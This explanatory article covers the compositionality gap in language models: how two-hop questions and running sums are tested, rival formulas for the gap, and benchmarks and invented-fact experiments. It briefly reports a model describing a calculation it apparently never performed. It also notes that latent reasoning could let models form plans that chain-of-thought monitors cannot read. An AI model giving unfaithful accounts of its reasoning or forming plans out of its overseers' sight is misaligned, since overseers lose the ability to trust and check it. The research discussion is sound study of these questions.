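# The compositionality gap: why language models that can do each step may fail the whole task

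## What it means to do the steps but fail the task

A language model has a compositionality gap when it fails a task but succeeds at each of the task's parts. A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing; ChatGPT and Claude are built on such models. A subtask is a part that a tester can pose and score separately, and the composite task is the whole. The gap appears in trivia questions that need two facts, in arithmetic, and in long procedures whose steps are all easy. Its size depends on the model, the task, and whether the model may write out its working before it answers.

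### Two examples

Answering the question "Who is the spouse of the performer of Imagine?" takes two factual lookups, one to find that John Lennon performed the song and another to find that his spouse was Yoko Ono. Each lookup is called a hop, and John Lennon, the intermediate answer that links them, is the bridge entity. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) writes the two facts as triplets, (Imagine, performer, John Lennon) and (John Lennon, spouse, Yoko Ono). The first triplet ends with the name that begins the second, and the two-hop question leaves that name out. A tester can give a model three sentences to complete: "The performer of Imagine is", "The spouse of John Lennon is" and "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". A model that completes the first two correctly but gets the third wrong has done the steps but failed the task.

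The other example needs no trivia. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a model a list of common five-letter English words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99 beside it. The model starts from a total of zero. At each turn it receives a word, has to find that word's number in the list, add it to the total and report the result. The list stays in view throughout, and the tester supplies the next word, so the model needs neither outside knowledge nor a plan. An invented run of five turns shows what can still go wrong:

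| Turn | Word | Number | Correct total | Model's total | Was this step correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | apple | 17 | 17 | 17 | yes |
| 2 | chair | −42 | −25 | −25 | yes |
| 3 | stone | 65 | 40 | 30 | no |
| 4 | river | 8 | 48 | 38 | yes |
| 5 | bread | −30 | 18 | 8 | yes |

At turn 3 the model writes 30, but −25 + 65 is 40. Turns 4 and 5 then add correctly to the wrong total. Sinha and colleagues score such runs in two ways. Step accuracy counts an update as correct if it follows from the model's previous total, even if that total was wrong. Task accuracy counts a run as correct at a given step only if it contains no mistakes up to that step. This run gets four of its five steps right but fails the task. Over fifty turns, a model that rarely gets a single addition wrong may still often finish with the wrong total.

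### How a model produces an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around it picks one, often the most probable, and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the lengthened text, running once for each token in the answer.

Each round is one pass through a neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such a network as layers of connected units, where each layer turns its input into a more abstract representation and passes it to the next. Training sets the strengths of these connections, which are called the model's weights. A mechanism called attention lets the computation at one token draw on other tokens in the text, so the word "spouse" can affect the computation at the word "Imagine". The models that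 Biran and colleagues examined have between 32 and 80 layers. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) describes the network as a sequence of blocks that an input has to pass through from first to last. Within one pass, the model can't return to an earlier layer, and it can only do a limited number of operations in sequence.

Suppose the tester demands an immediate answer to the Imagine question. The model has to produce "Yoko" as the very next token, so a single pass must get from the song to Lennon and from Lennon to his wife, with nothing on the page in between. Reasoning of this kind, which takes place inside the network and leaves no written intermediate steps, is latent reasoning. (The name may take several tokens and therefore several passes, but none of those tokens is the bridge entity.)

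If the tester lets the model work step by step, it can first write that the performer of Imagine is John Lennon. Those words become part of the text that the model reads on every later pass, so only a one-hop question remains. Written-out reasoning that comes before an answer is called a chain of thought. Like scrap paper, it stores intermediate results, so the model doesn't have to hold them within a single pass. Developers now train many models to produce long chains of thought by default. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls these models reasoning systems and notes that they solve harder problems by repeatedly breaking a task into smaller steps. However, a chain of thought is not necessarily an accurate record of the computation that led to the answer. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a model that sometimes claimed to have run a calculation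 when researchers could find no trace of it inside the network.

The running sum is somewhere between the two. With one word per turn, the model does each lookup and addition latently, but it can always read the previous total. Sinha and colleagues can also give the model many words in one turn and ask only for the final total. If the model may not write anything else, this is a different test, because it has to do the whole string of additions latently.

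### Where the facts come from

Experiments on the gap differ in how the model gets the facts it needs. Most of what a model can recall comes from pre-training, the long first stage of training on an enormous collection of text. Developers usually follow this with fine-tuning, which is further training on smaller, chosen sets of examples. Both stages change the model's weights, so the model already has the fact when the question arrives. In-context information is instead supplied in the prompt, the text the model receives along with the question. It leaves the weights unchanged, and the model loses access to the fact once the prompt is gone.

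The running sum relies only on in-context information, because the prompt contains the list of words and numbers. The Imagine question relies on facts from pre-training, which makes it natural but hard to interpret, since nobody can easily check what the training text contained. Balesni and colleagues therefore invented facts, such as that a character called Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They fine-tuned models on these facts, wording each one thirty different ways so that a model would learn the fact and not just one sentence, and then asked in which city Russ's spouse was born. Because the couple is fictional, the pre-training text can't have supplied the joint answer. They could also put both facts together in the prompt, or pair an invented fact with a real one. A finding about facts learned in one of these ways may not hold for the others.

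### What can go wrong

A model may fail a composite task for at least three reasons. It may be unable to do one of the steps reliably, it may be able to do each step but not combine them, or it may combine them well enough once or twice but make a mistake somewhere in a long series. An overall score does not distinguish between these causes.

Unreliable parts are the easiest to overlook, because a tester who has seen one correct answer tends to assume the model can do that part. Saying that a model "knows" a fact means that it reliably returns the right answer, and a model might complete "The performer of Imagine is" correctly but fail on "Who recorded Imagine?" Testers can check this by asking for the same part several times and in several wordings. Wording can also make a model look worse than it is. In *oLMpics*, Talmor, Elazar and colleagues (2019) tried multiple phrasings of each test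 and kept the one on which the models did best on average, but still warned that a failure might be due to the phrasing rather than a missing skill. If a part really is missing, more training, the prompt or a search tool can supply it.

Fixing the individual steps doesn't help when the model fails to combine them. For example, a model may always name John Lennon as a song's performer and Yoko Ono as Lennon's spouse, yet fail when asked for the spouse of the song's performer. To isolate such cases, a tester has to discard every question on which the model gets a step wrong. Biran and colleagues did this for the failures they studied, keeping only those where the model had answered both hops correctly in isolation. Comparing answers to the same questions with and without a chain of thought then shows whether writing down the bridge entity, here John Lennon, is enough to restore the correct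 answer. If it is, the obvious remedy is to let the model write out its reasoning. Anyone who needs quick answers with no visible reasoning has to improve how the model combines the steps within the forward pass.

Detecting accumulated errors takes a different experiment, one that varies the number of steps. A two-hop test cannot reveal them, however many questions it contains, because each question requires only one join. The tester has to run the same procedure for five, fifty and five hundred steps, recording both step accuracy and task accuracy. Better knowledge of individual facts would not help a model that already has all the facts in its prompt. More accurate steps would help, and so would noticing and undoing mistakes or handing the additions to a calculator program.

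These causes can produce similar results. If a model gets each hop right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will answer about 81% of two-hop questions correctly even if it joins facts perfectly. A reader could mistake the other 19% for failures to join facts. In the running sum, a model that misreads the number beside "stone" whenever that word appears will have the wrong total after fifty turns, but the number of turns has little to do with the error.

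In long tasks outside the laboratory, the model usually also has to work out what the steps are. Sinha and colleagues call this planning, and they call carrying out the plan execution. Their example is an agent (a model equipped with tools so that it can act for a user) that books flights. In planning, it might decide to check times, baggage allowance and reviews for each flight, apply any discounts, and then choose on cost and travel time. It then has to execute those steps. The wording of the Imagine question already contains the plan, and the running sum supplies it turn by turn. When a model must make its own plan, planning is another step that may be unreliable, and testers often find it harder to score than a lookup.

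Correct answers need scrutiny too, because a model can give one without combining the steps. Anthropic's researchers illustrate this with a question about the capital of the state where Dallas is located. A model could work out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it could repeat the answer after seeing the same question in training. This shortcut would be scored as correct, but it is no evidence that the model could combine two facts it had never seen together.

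### Why evaluators care

Most tests of language models consist of short items, which are easy to write, quick to run, and often possible for a program to mark against an answer key. But people tend to want to use the results to judge longer work, such as whether a system can complete a software project or act for a user over several hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" between scores on tests before release and performance in real use. It notes that simple errors can derail a system in a multi-step project and that an ordinary pop-up advertisement on a website can make an entire task fail. Those judgements rest on evidence published before December 2025, and newer models may do better, but it would still be hard to infer from short tests whether a model can complete a long task.

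An evaluator who sees near-perfect scores on single steps may wrongly expect a model to do well on long tasks. Another who sees a model fail at a long but simple procedure may wrongly conclude that it cannot reason at all. Sinha and colleagues think that researchers have made this second mistake, treating failures of execution as failures of reasoning. They add that short tests can hide progress, since an improvement in step accuracy that barely changes the score on a one-step test may greatly extend the length of task a model can finish.

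Balesni and colleagues also care about this failure because it affects oversight. Some developers hope to catch harmful plans by monitoring a model's chain of thought. If models could not combine even two facts without writing out the steps, they would have to write out any complicated plan, and a monitor could read it. The failure could then make models easier to supervise, even though it makes them less useful. Monitoring offers less assurance if models can combine facts internally.

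### Origin of the term

Datasets of multi-hop questions, such as HotpotQA (2018), predate today's chatbots. In 2019, Talmor and colleagues asked whether language models have an internal mechanism for answering such questions. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in missing words rather than continue a prompt. One of their eight tasks contained questions such as "When did the band where John Lennon played first form?", with three possible answers. They fine-tuned each model on the individual facts it would need before fine-tuning it on the composed questions, to avoid mistaking a missing fact for a missing skill. According to *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025), Press and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family in 2022 on two-hop questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts, and introduced the term "compositionality gap" for a model's failure to solve a composition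 when it can solve each hop separately.

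## How the gap is measured

Press and colleagues named the gap in 2022, but later papers use the name for different formulas, which can give quite different numbers for the same set of answers. Suppose a tester asks a model 100 two-hop questions and also asks about each hop separately. The model gets the first hop right on 80 questions, the second hop right on 80, and both right on 64. It answers 44 of the two-hop questions correctly, including 40 of the 64 for which it got both hops right.

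### Four formulas for one set of answers

That leaves 24 questions on which the model got both hops right but failed the joined question. A tester could report the result in at least four ways:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Failures as a share of all questions | 24 / 100 | 24% |
| Failures as a share of questions with both hops right | 24 / 64 | 37.5% |
| Drop from single-hop accuracy | 80 − 44 | 36 points |
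| Shortfall against the independence baseline | (0.80 × 0.80) − 0.44 | 20 points |

Later papers credit Press and colleagues with three of these. The text of *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* defines the gap as the proportion of examples on which a model gets both hops right and the composition wrong, which gives 24%. Its chart comparing models plots the conditional version, which counts only examples where the model got every hop right and gives 37.5%. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) describe the gap as the drop from single-hop to multi-hop accuracy, or 36 points. Elsewhere they treat Press's procedure as a filter that keeps only questions whose sub-questions the model can answer, which fits the conditional formula. Readers therefore learn little from a reported "compositionality gap of 40%" unless they know what the 40% is a share of.

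*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* uses the conditional formula to measure the gap in newer models, from 2024 and early 2025. It pools four tasks with 100 examples each. One task is to go from a book to its author to the author's birth year. In Meta's Llama 3 models, the gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters (weights) to 39% at 405 billion, with no improvement between the 70-billion model and the instruction-tuned 405-billion one. The gap was 49% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 18% for its reasoning model o4-mini.

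The 20-point shortfall uses a different measure, which Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues introduced in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024). They took word problems from GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics questions, and chained them in pairs so that the answer to one problem became a quantity X in the next. If a model's accuracy is S₁ on the first problems and S₂ on the second ones with the correct value of X filled in, they expect it to solve a fraction S₁ × S₂ of the pairs, the independence baseline. Their "reasoning gap" is Δ = S_comp − S₁ × S₂, where S_comp is the accuracy on pairs, so a model that does worse than expected gets a negative score. In the example, Δ is −0.20. Most of the 2024 models they tested fell short of the baseline. Cheaper models fell short by 2 to 12 times as much as more expensive models from the same family, even though they did about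 as well, or only slightly worse, on single problems.

Multiplying the two rates assumes that success on one hop is independent of success on the other. The invented example fits this assumption exactly, since 64 is 80% of 80. Real questions often don't fit it, because a question about a famous song, for example, tends to be easy on both hops. Suppose the model had got both hops right on the same 80 questions, with 40 of its 44 correct joined answers among them. The failures would then be 40% of all questions and 50% of those with both hops right. The drop from single-hop accuracy would still be 36 points and the shortfall still 20, because neither calculation uses the number of questions with both hops right.

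The other formulas also have problems. Failures as a share of all questions can rise simply because a model learns more facts. For example, a model might always fail 37.5% of the joined questions for which it knows both hops. If it knows both hops for 64 out of 100 questions, its score is 24%. If it learns the hops for the other 36, its score rises to 37.5%, although it has become no worse at combining facts. The conditional formula avoids this problem, but it tests each model on a different set of questions. A model that knows more facts is tested on more obscure questions, whose hops may be harder to combine.

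The four formulas give the same result when a model gets all the parts right. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports on 20 two-hop chains, for example from Hamlet to Denmark to Denmark's capital. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, got every first and second hop right but only 12 of the joined questions, a gap of 40% by all four formulas. A different wording of the joined questions raised the count to 14 and cut the gap to 30%, but 20 questions are too few to choose between those figures.

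### Does the model really know the parts?

Asking for each hop only once can produce a gap where there is none. Imagine a model that recalls any given fact on 80% of attempts, at random, and that never makes a mistake in joining facts. If a tester asks for each hop once, it gets both right on about 64 questions out of 100. To answer the joined question it has to recall both facts again, and on 36% of attempts at least one of them fails to come. The conditional formula then gives a gap of 36% for a model that has no trouble joining anything. (The independence baseline gets this case right: it predicts 64 correct joined answers, and the model gives 64.)

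Yu and colleagues designed a "double-gate protocol" to remove such cases. For the wording gate, they test the model on every fact in several paraphrases and accept the fact only if the model is right each time. For the sub-question gate, they ask each part in isolation. A composite question counts only if all its parts pass both gates, and they call the share of these questions that the model still gets wrong its "residual composition failure". This is the conditional formula with a stricter filter. Adding the wording gate removed 15% to 44% of the questions that had passed the sub-question gate, but it lowered the overall failure rates by only 2.5 to 9.8 percentage points. Unstable facts therefore explained some of the gap in these models, but most of it remained.

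The benchmark has 390 questions about the dates of historical events, at depths from 2 to 11, which the models answer from memory. Depth is roughly the number of dates a question requires. Unlike the hops in a chain, the dates don't depend on each other, so the model can recall each one separately but then has to compare them. At depth 2, it says which of two events came first. At greater depths, it ranks several events, or picks the one that followed a given event or fell between two others.

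Three of the models had nearly the same factual stability, between 87.7% and 89.9%, but different failure rates at depth 2. Qwen3-8B failed on 0% of the questions that passed both gates, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12%, and DeepHermes-3 on 47%. Yu and colleagues call this pattern "composition collapse" and argue that ordinary benchmark scores hide it. The models differ in how their developers trained them after pre-training. Qwen3's training included reinforcement learning, in which the model tried out answers and training strengthened whatever led to the ones a program verified as correct. DeepHermes learned by imitating written-out reasoning from other models.

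The depth-2 percentages rest on 17, 25 and 19 questions. In other words, Qwen3 made no mistakes, Qwen2.5 made three and DeepHermes made nine. Exact 95% confidence intervals calculated from these counts run from 0 to 20% for Qwen3, from 3 to 31% for Qwen2.5, and from 24 to 71% for DeepHermes. DeepHermes very probably did worse than Qwen3 on questions of this kind, but three wrong answers are not much to separate Qwen2.5 from Qwen3. The paper's appendices also report larger sets of short questions, and there the contrast looks different:

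| Question set | Qwen3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | DeepHermes-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main benchmark, depth 2 | 0% of 17 | 12% of 25 | 47% of 19 |
| Short chains built from facts that several models know | 0% of 360 | 10.8% of 360 | 16.4% of 360 |
| Mixed scientific and historical facts | 21% of 100 | 26.5% of 98 | 23.9% of 88 |

On the 360 short chains, the models rank in the same order, but the 47-point difference shrinks to 16 points. On the mixed set, the three models score about the same. The first two sets support the finding that models with equal knowledge can differ in how well they use it, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the questions.

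Longer questions were harder for every model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed on 69.8% of the eligible questions at depth 4 and 81.1% at depth 8. But the kind of question mattered at least as much as its length. At depth 4, Qwen3 failed on 38.5% of the questions about what followed a given event and on 92.9% of the ranking questions. The two gates can't account for that difference, because neither tests comparing or sorting. A model that recalled four dates correctly but was bad at putting numbers in order would pass both gates, and its errors would count as failures of composition.

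### Training and chain of thought in the same study

Differently trained models also differ in other ways, so Yu and colleagues gave a single model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, further reinforcement learning on composite questions, rewarding mainly the correct final answer. After training on depths 2 and 4, failure at depth 4 fell from 69.8% to 24.5%, while factual stability changed by at most a few points. Failure fell less at the depths left out of training, from 78.9% to 59.5% at depth 6 and from 81.1% to 74.2% at depth 8. A longer run that included all four depths lowered failure at depth 8 to 36.0%. Training the model instead to imitate correct answers to the same questions from depths 2 and 4 lowered failure at depth 4 only to 63.8%. Training it to imitate reasoning followed by an answer raised failure at that depth from 69.8% to 76.9%.

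They conclude that a model can learn to combine facts at the depths it is trained on but carries little of this ability over to longer questions. Memorisation may explain part of the result. The paper reports using 120 training questions for depths 2 and 4 and 300 for all four depths. The benchmark has exactly the same numbers of questions at these depths, and the paper mentions no separate training set. If the model was trained on the questions later used to test it, it could have memorised some of the answers, which would produce large gains at the trained depths and small ones elsewhere. The improvement at depth 6 is harder to explain this way, because the model had not seen any questions of that length.

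Longer written reasoning also reduced failure. Qwen3-8B has a thinking mode that produces a long chain of thought. With this mode off, its failure rate rose from 56.8% at depth 4 to 92.3% at depth 8. With it on, the rate was 28.6% at depth 4, 18.8% at depth 6 and 23.1% at depth 8. Yu and colleagues call this a three- to fivefold reduction, although it is twofold at depth 4 and fourfold at depth 8. They infer that much of the difficulty lies in how much computation the model does while generating its answer. When they told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to think step by step, failure did not fall at depth 2 and fell by less than half at greater depths, from 69.8% to 39.3% at depth 4, from 78.9% to 68.8% at depth 6 and from 81.1% to 55.6% at depth 8.

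The experiment also compares a little reasoning with a lot, rather than with none, because the standard prompt already asks for one to four sentences of reasoning. Thinking changed which facts passed the wording gate, so the two conditions cover slightly different questions. All the models have between 7 and 13 billion parameters, which makes them far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and some of the deeper conditions contain fewer than fifteen questions after filtering. The figures are therefore poor evidence about how often a current frontier model would fail, but they do show that the gates are a workable method.

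### What counts as a right answer

In the invented example, the model answered four joined questions correctly despite missing at least one of the hops. It may have guessed or used a shortcut, as a model easily could on the chain from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Such answers shrink the shortfall against the independence baseline. The conditional formula excludes these four answers, but it doesn't show how many of the other 40 also came from shortcuts, since a model can know both hops without using them. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* found correct answers with no detectable trace of the bridge entity inside the network. Some researchers have built question sets that exclude shortcuts as far as possible.

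Multiple-choice questions make guessing easier still. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 four-hop questions, each with four answer options and a breakdown into steps. One question asks which political party was founded in the country of *Candida*'s author a certain number of years before 1968. That number is how many three-person committees can be formed from seven people. The steps are to name Bernard Shaw, then Ireland, calculate 35, and identify the Irish party founded 35 years before 1968, which is Fine Gael. A tester can ask each step separately, with the correct earlier answers filled in.

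On questions where the models got all four steps right, they chose the correct final answer only about 60% of the time when they had to answer directly, averaged over a range of models up to early 2026. By the conditional formula, that is a gap of roughly 40%. Using a chain of thought raised accuracy by about 22 points. The benefit shrank as more steps were wrong and vanished when three of the four were. This is what one would expect if writing out the reasoning helps a model combine facts but can't supply missing ones.

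The independence baseline gives a different result on the same benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, answering directly, got 85.6%, 87.0%, 84.8% and 66.1% on the four steps. The product of these scores is about 42%, but the model answered 49% of the whole questions correctly, so by this measure it has no gap. The same questions may be easy at every step, which would make the product too low. If a model that failed a step also guessed at random among the four options, it would be right a quarter of the time, and the expected score would rise from 42% to about 56%, which is higher than the 49% GPT-5.4 got. This correction is rough because the scores on the single steps also include lucky guesses.

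Scoring each step can also show where a chain breaks, and here the last step was always the weakest. When models answered directly and had to rely on their own earlier answers, they got step 4 wrong 33.0% of the time. With the correct earlier answers supplied, they still got it wrong 28.3% of the time, so inherited mistakes added less than 5 percentage points. Gu and colleagues interpret this as an inherent bottleneck in later-stage reasoning. But the step about the Irish party already contains two operations, subtracting 35 from 1968 and recalling who founded what in 1933. If many final steps are like this, they are hard because they are small composite tasks themselves, and their position in the chain may matter little.

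Free-text answers have the opposite problem, since a correct answer may be marked wrong. When Gu and colleagues let Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 reason in writing, its multiple-choice score rose from 55% to 73%, but its exact-match score on open-ended questions fell from 21% to 15%. They read the responses and found that the model often buried the answer in long prose, where the scoring program couldn't find it. Yu and colleagues used another language model to grade answers and compared its grades with a human's on 225 cases, deliberately including many doubtful ones. The grading model accepted only 57% of the answers that the human considered correct. Such errors can look like failures of composition, so Yu and colleagues describe their failure rates as upper bounds.

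The prompt format can change a model's answers. Yu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 122 questions whose facts had passed the wording gate, each in three formats. The model got 26% right when the prompt asked for brief reasoning, 20% when it asked for the answer alone in the same layout, and 16% in plain text. In plain text, the model answered that the evidence was insufficient on 46% of the questions, compared with 3% when the prompt asked for reasoning. It gave the same final answer in all three formats on only 24 of the 122 questions. A compositionality gap is therefore always specific to the prompt used, and a tester who uses one format for the parts and another for the whole may be measuring the difference between the formats.

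### Subtasks that change inside the whole

A step can also become harder because it is part of a longer task. In the pairs of word problems that Hosseini and colleagues used, the first problem doesn't depend on the second, so a model should solve it equally well alone or in a pair. Several models did worse in the pair, overlooking details such as the word "each" or an amount given per month. Even models that solved the first problem correctly often did worse on the second than when it was given alone with the first problem's answer filled in. Comparing the two single-problem scores with the score on pairs would not separate these two effects.

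*STaD* (An, Kadhe and colleagues, 2026) tries to separate three kinds of failure: a model may lack a skill, be unable to combine several skills, or have a skill but fail to apply it within a larger problem. A stronger "teacher" model splits each problem into steps and works out the intermediate answers. The model being tested then gets several versions of the problem, which reveal the answer to the first step, then to the first two, and so on up to all but the last. The smallest number of revealed answers that lets the model finish correctly shows where it needed help. In one example, a model has to work out how much Janet earns from selling eggs by adding up the eggs she uses, subtracting them from the total and multiplying the rest by the price. It still fails when given the sum, but succeeds when also given the result of the subtraction.

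This alone doesn't show whether the model can't subtract at all or can't subtract as part of this problem, so An and colleagues also test each step in isolation. If a model often fails at a skill both alone and in the full problem, it probably lacks the skill. If it does well alone but often gets stuck on that skill in the full problem, the context is the more likely cause. If it needs several answers revealed together, it may have trouble combining the steps. To check that the revealed text wasn't helping in some other way, they replaced the intermediate values with uninformative placeholders. Accuracy on problems that the models had solved with help dropped from 100% to about 12%.

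They applied the method to six models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of harder mathematics problems, and a set of calculations with dates and times. Models with similar overall scores needed help in different places. Llama-3.2-3B and the 2-billion-parameter version of IBM's Granite solved 19% and 18% of the date and time calculations, but Llama tended to need help with single skills such as reading dates, and Granite with combinations of skills. A combination that was easy for one model could also be hard for another. On 61 problems that mixed unit conversion with arithmetic on durations, Qwen2.5-7B solved 67% unaided and the rest with help. Llama-3.2-3B solved 10% unaided and couldn't solve 59% even when shown every answer except the last.

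The evidence that combining skills is a separate difficulty is less clear. Qwen2.5-7B solved 22% of problems about finding meeting times when it was told where people's schedules overlap, and 44% when it was also told the number of available slots. An and colleagues take this as a sign that the two skills interact. But each revealed answer leaves less work to do, so some increase would appear even if the skills did not interact.

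STaD's case for skills that fail only in context has a similar weakness. The paper lists arithmetic on durations and reading dates written in ordinary language among the skills that look "relatively well mastered" in isolation, but the models scored 42% to 71% on the first and 23% to 35% on the second. Skills this unreliable would often fail in a longer problem anyway. The isolated scores may also be untrustworthy. On GSM8K, the models solved 78% to 94% of whole problems but scored only 11% to 29% on extracting the quantities from the text. They could hardly have solved the problems without extracting the quantities, so the isolated test must be harder than the real step or scored more strictly. STaD's approach can find where a given model gets stuck, which is useful for choosing training data, but its labels for the cause depend on the accuracy of the isolated tests.

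In *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) avoid some of this by classifying individual problems instead of averaging over skills. They test whether a model can solve each intermediate step of a mathematics problem, then give it the whole problem along with every step and its answer. They count a composition gap only if the model solved every step alone and still fails the whole problem. Across six models with up to 671 billion parameters, this happened on 33% to 48% of 354 problems, or 24% to 37% after they removed probable grading errors. The rates are high partly because they kept only problems that one small model had failed as a whole while solving the parts. They also counted a step as solved if the model got it right at least once in eight attempts, a test that a model with a one-in-five chance of success would pass on 83% of steps. However, unreliable steps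 can't easily explain the failures, because the models were given the answers to those steps.

Wang and colleagues never pose the final step separately, because its answer is essentially the answer to the whole problem. If a model fails only because that step is too hard, the test still counts this as a failure to combine the steps. The dates benchmark has the same problem with sorting, and STaD has it with its last step. For a problem about eggs, the tester could at least pose the last multiplication as a separate question. But in harder mathematics, seeing how the intermediate results fit together may be most of the difficulty, and whether a failure there counts as a missing subtask or as a compositionality gap depends on how the tester divided up the problem.

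## Combining known facts without written reasoning

Which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born? To answer without writing anything down, a model is supposed to get from Johansson to 1984, and from 1984 to the United States. But Johansson is American, so a model that has often seen her name near "United States" can give the right answer without using the year or the Olympics.

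Shortcuts like this one cast doubt on much of the early evidence for latent reasoning. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) checked the celebrity questions that Press and colleagues wrote for their 2022 tests. They searched Dolma, a public collection of training text, for places where the person in the question and the answer appear together. They found at least one for 85% of the questions, and for every question in three of the 17 question types, including the one about the capital of a person's country. A model could therefore have taken a shortcut on most of the questions, though this doesn't prove that any model did.

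### Questions without shortcuts

Yang and colleagues then built SOCRATES, a question set with as few shortcuts as possible. They used Wikidata, a public database, to find pairs of facts that share a bridge entity. They dropped pairs whose two ends have some other obvious connection, as in the Johansson question, and pairs where a name reveals the bridge, as "University of Washington" does. Then they searched about 4.8 billion documents from public training collections and removed every question whose starting point and answer appeared in the same document. This left 7,232 questions. Some ask for the national anthem of the country where a given university is located, and others ask who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year a given person was born.

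When a model answers a question correctly, the testers also ask it without the name, leaving only the year "the person" was born. If the model still gets it right, it may have been guessing, so they discard the question. They also discard it if the model writes the bridge entity before its answer or lists several candidates. Among the remaining questions for which the model got both hops right, they report the share where the joined answer was also right. The conditional formula gives the share where it was wrong, so a score of 8% is a gap of 92%.

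They tested 41 models available in 2024. These are the scores of the two best:

| Bridge entity | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Country | 84.5% | 82.6% |
| Year | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| All questions | 7.6% | 8.4% |

The overall scores are so low because 96% of the questions have a year as their bridge and only 2% have a country. GPT-4o would have scored about 45% on a set with equal numbers of both. The country scores come from at most 166 questions, so they are uncertain by several points, but that is far too little to explain a difference of more than 75 points.

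Missing knowledge can't explain the difference either, because the score includes only questions for which the model knew both facts. When GPT-4o could write out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of the joined questions correctly, and questions involving years were only slightly harder for it. Yang and colleagues suspect that pre-training text presents facts about countries together more often than facts about years. An article about a university may well also say something about its country, but few writers have reason to connect a footballer's year of birth with that year's Nobel Prize.

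Larger models did only slightly better. On questions where both models knew both hops, GPT-4o beat GPT-4o mini by 6.7 percentage points, and Gemini 1.5 Pro beat Gemini 1.5 Flash by 2.4. The precautions against shortcuts affected scores more than model size did. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test without them, keeping the same mix of question types, the average score was about three times as high.

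The researchers couldn't search the training text of GPT-4o or Claude, which isn't public, so they used Google to look for the same pairs of names across the web. Scores on some question types stayed high even after this check. They could be more certain about OLMo 7B, a small model whose full training text is public, in the order used for training. At some point in its training, OLMo gave both single facts correctly for 110 of the questions, excluding those it might have guessed. It answered 13 of the joined questions correctly at some point, and in 12 of those cases it had learned the single facts first. One of them asked for the national anthem of the country where Manuel S. Enverga University Foundation is located, which is the Philippines. OLMo had not been trained on any passage containing both the university and the anthem, so it very probably combined the two facts, though it did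 this for only about one question in eight.

### Invented facts

Searching training text for names can miss a document, or a passage that refers to someone by another name. Invented couples such as Russ and Hay avoid this problem. If the new training text keeps the fact that Russ is married to Hay apart from the fact that Hay was born in the city of Showing, a model can connect Russ to Showing only by using both facts. A model that does better than chance must therefore have combined them.

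Balesni and colleagues made up 693 such couples. For 450 of them, the training data contained the single facts and the joint question, answered both with and without reasoning so that the model could learn the kind of task. For the other 243, the training data contained only the single facts, in separate documents, and the model had to answer the joint question in the test.

Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts, and they did well on questions that combined them when they could reason in writing. Without written reasoning, all four performed at chance. A model can get every answer wrong and still give the right answer a higher probability than chance, so Balesni and colleagues also compared the probabilities that Llama and Qwen gave to the correct cities with those for cities taken at random from other questions. The two were about the same.

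The paper was first titled *The Two-Hop Curse* (2024), with a subtitle saying that models trained on A→B and B→C fail to learn A→C. The later version has a milder title and describes models as "undeniably capable" of latent two-hop reasoning, based on experiments in which the model was given the facts in other ways.

In one of these, each training document contained both facts about a couple. Llama could then answer some of the questions that required both facts without writing out its reasoning, although its accuracy could drop when other text separated the facts. This is weak evidence of composition because, as Balesni and colleagues point out, a model that reads about Russ and Showing in the same document can learn to connect them directly, without going through Hay.

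In another experiment, Llama received no extra training. The prompt contained both facts, shuffled among facts about ten other couples, and the model again answered, without writing out its reasoning, some questions that required combining the two. It couldn't have memorised the answers, but it also didn't have to recall the facts, because they were in the prompt.

The most convincing success combined an invented fact with a real one. Llama learned, for example, that Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language is Scala. It then had to answer questions such as who created Nadia Hassan-Virtanen's favourite programming language, or when that language was released. Across 17 sets of invented facts, the model recalled more than 99% of the new facts and knew roughly 65% of the real ones. Without written reasoning, it correctly answered about 20% of the questions that required both. This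 is well above chance, and since Nadia Hassan-Virtanen doesn't exist, no earlier text can have linked her to the creator of Scala.

Twenty percent is still far below what the model's knowledge would allow. If knowing one fact were independent of knowing the other, Llama would know both for about 64% of questions (0.99 × 0.65), which is 44 points higher. Even if all its correct joint answers came from those questions, it failed on roughly 70% of them.

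Experiments with invented facts may underestimate how well a model combines facts. A model may store facts from fine-tuning differently from facts from pre-training. Each invented bridge, such as Hay, also appears in exactly two facts and one joint question, whereas John Lennon appears in a great many facts, and text about him often uses several together. Earlier research found that small models needed enough joint questions per individual fact before they learned to combine facts instead of memorising the answers.

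But the test with Scala succeeded, which it shouldn't have if fine-tuned facts were simply unsuitable for combining. Balesni and colleagues call this surprising and don't explain it. They had ruled out three possible causes: the number of passes through the training data, the size of each weight update and the number of wordings.

### Facts that a model has seen in combination

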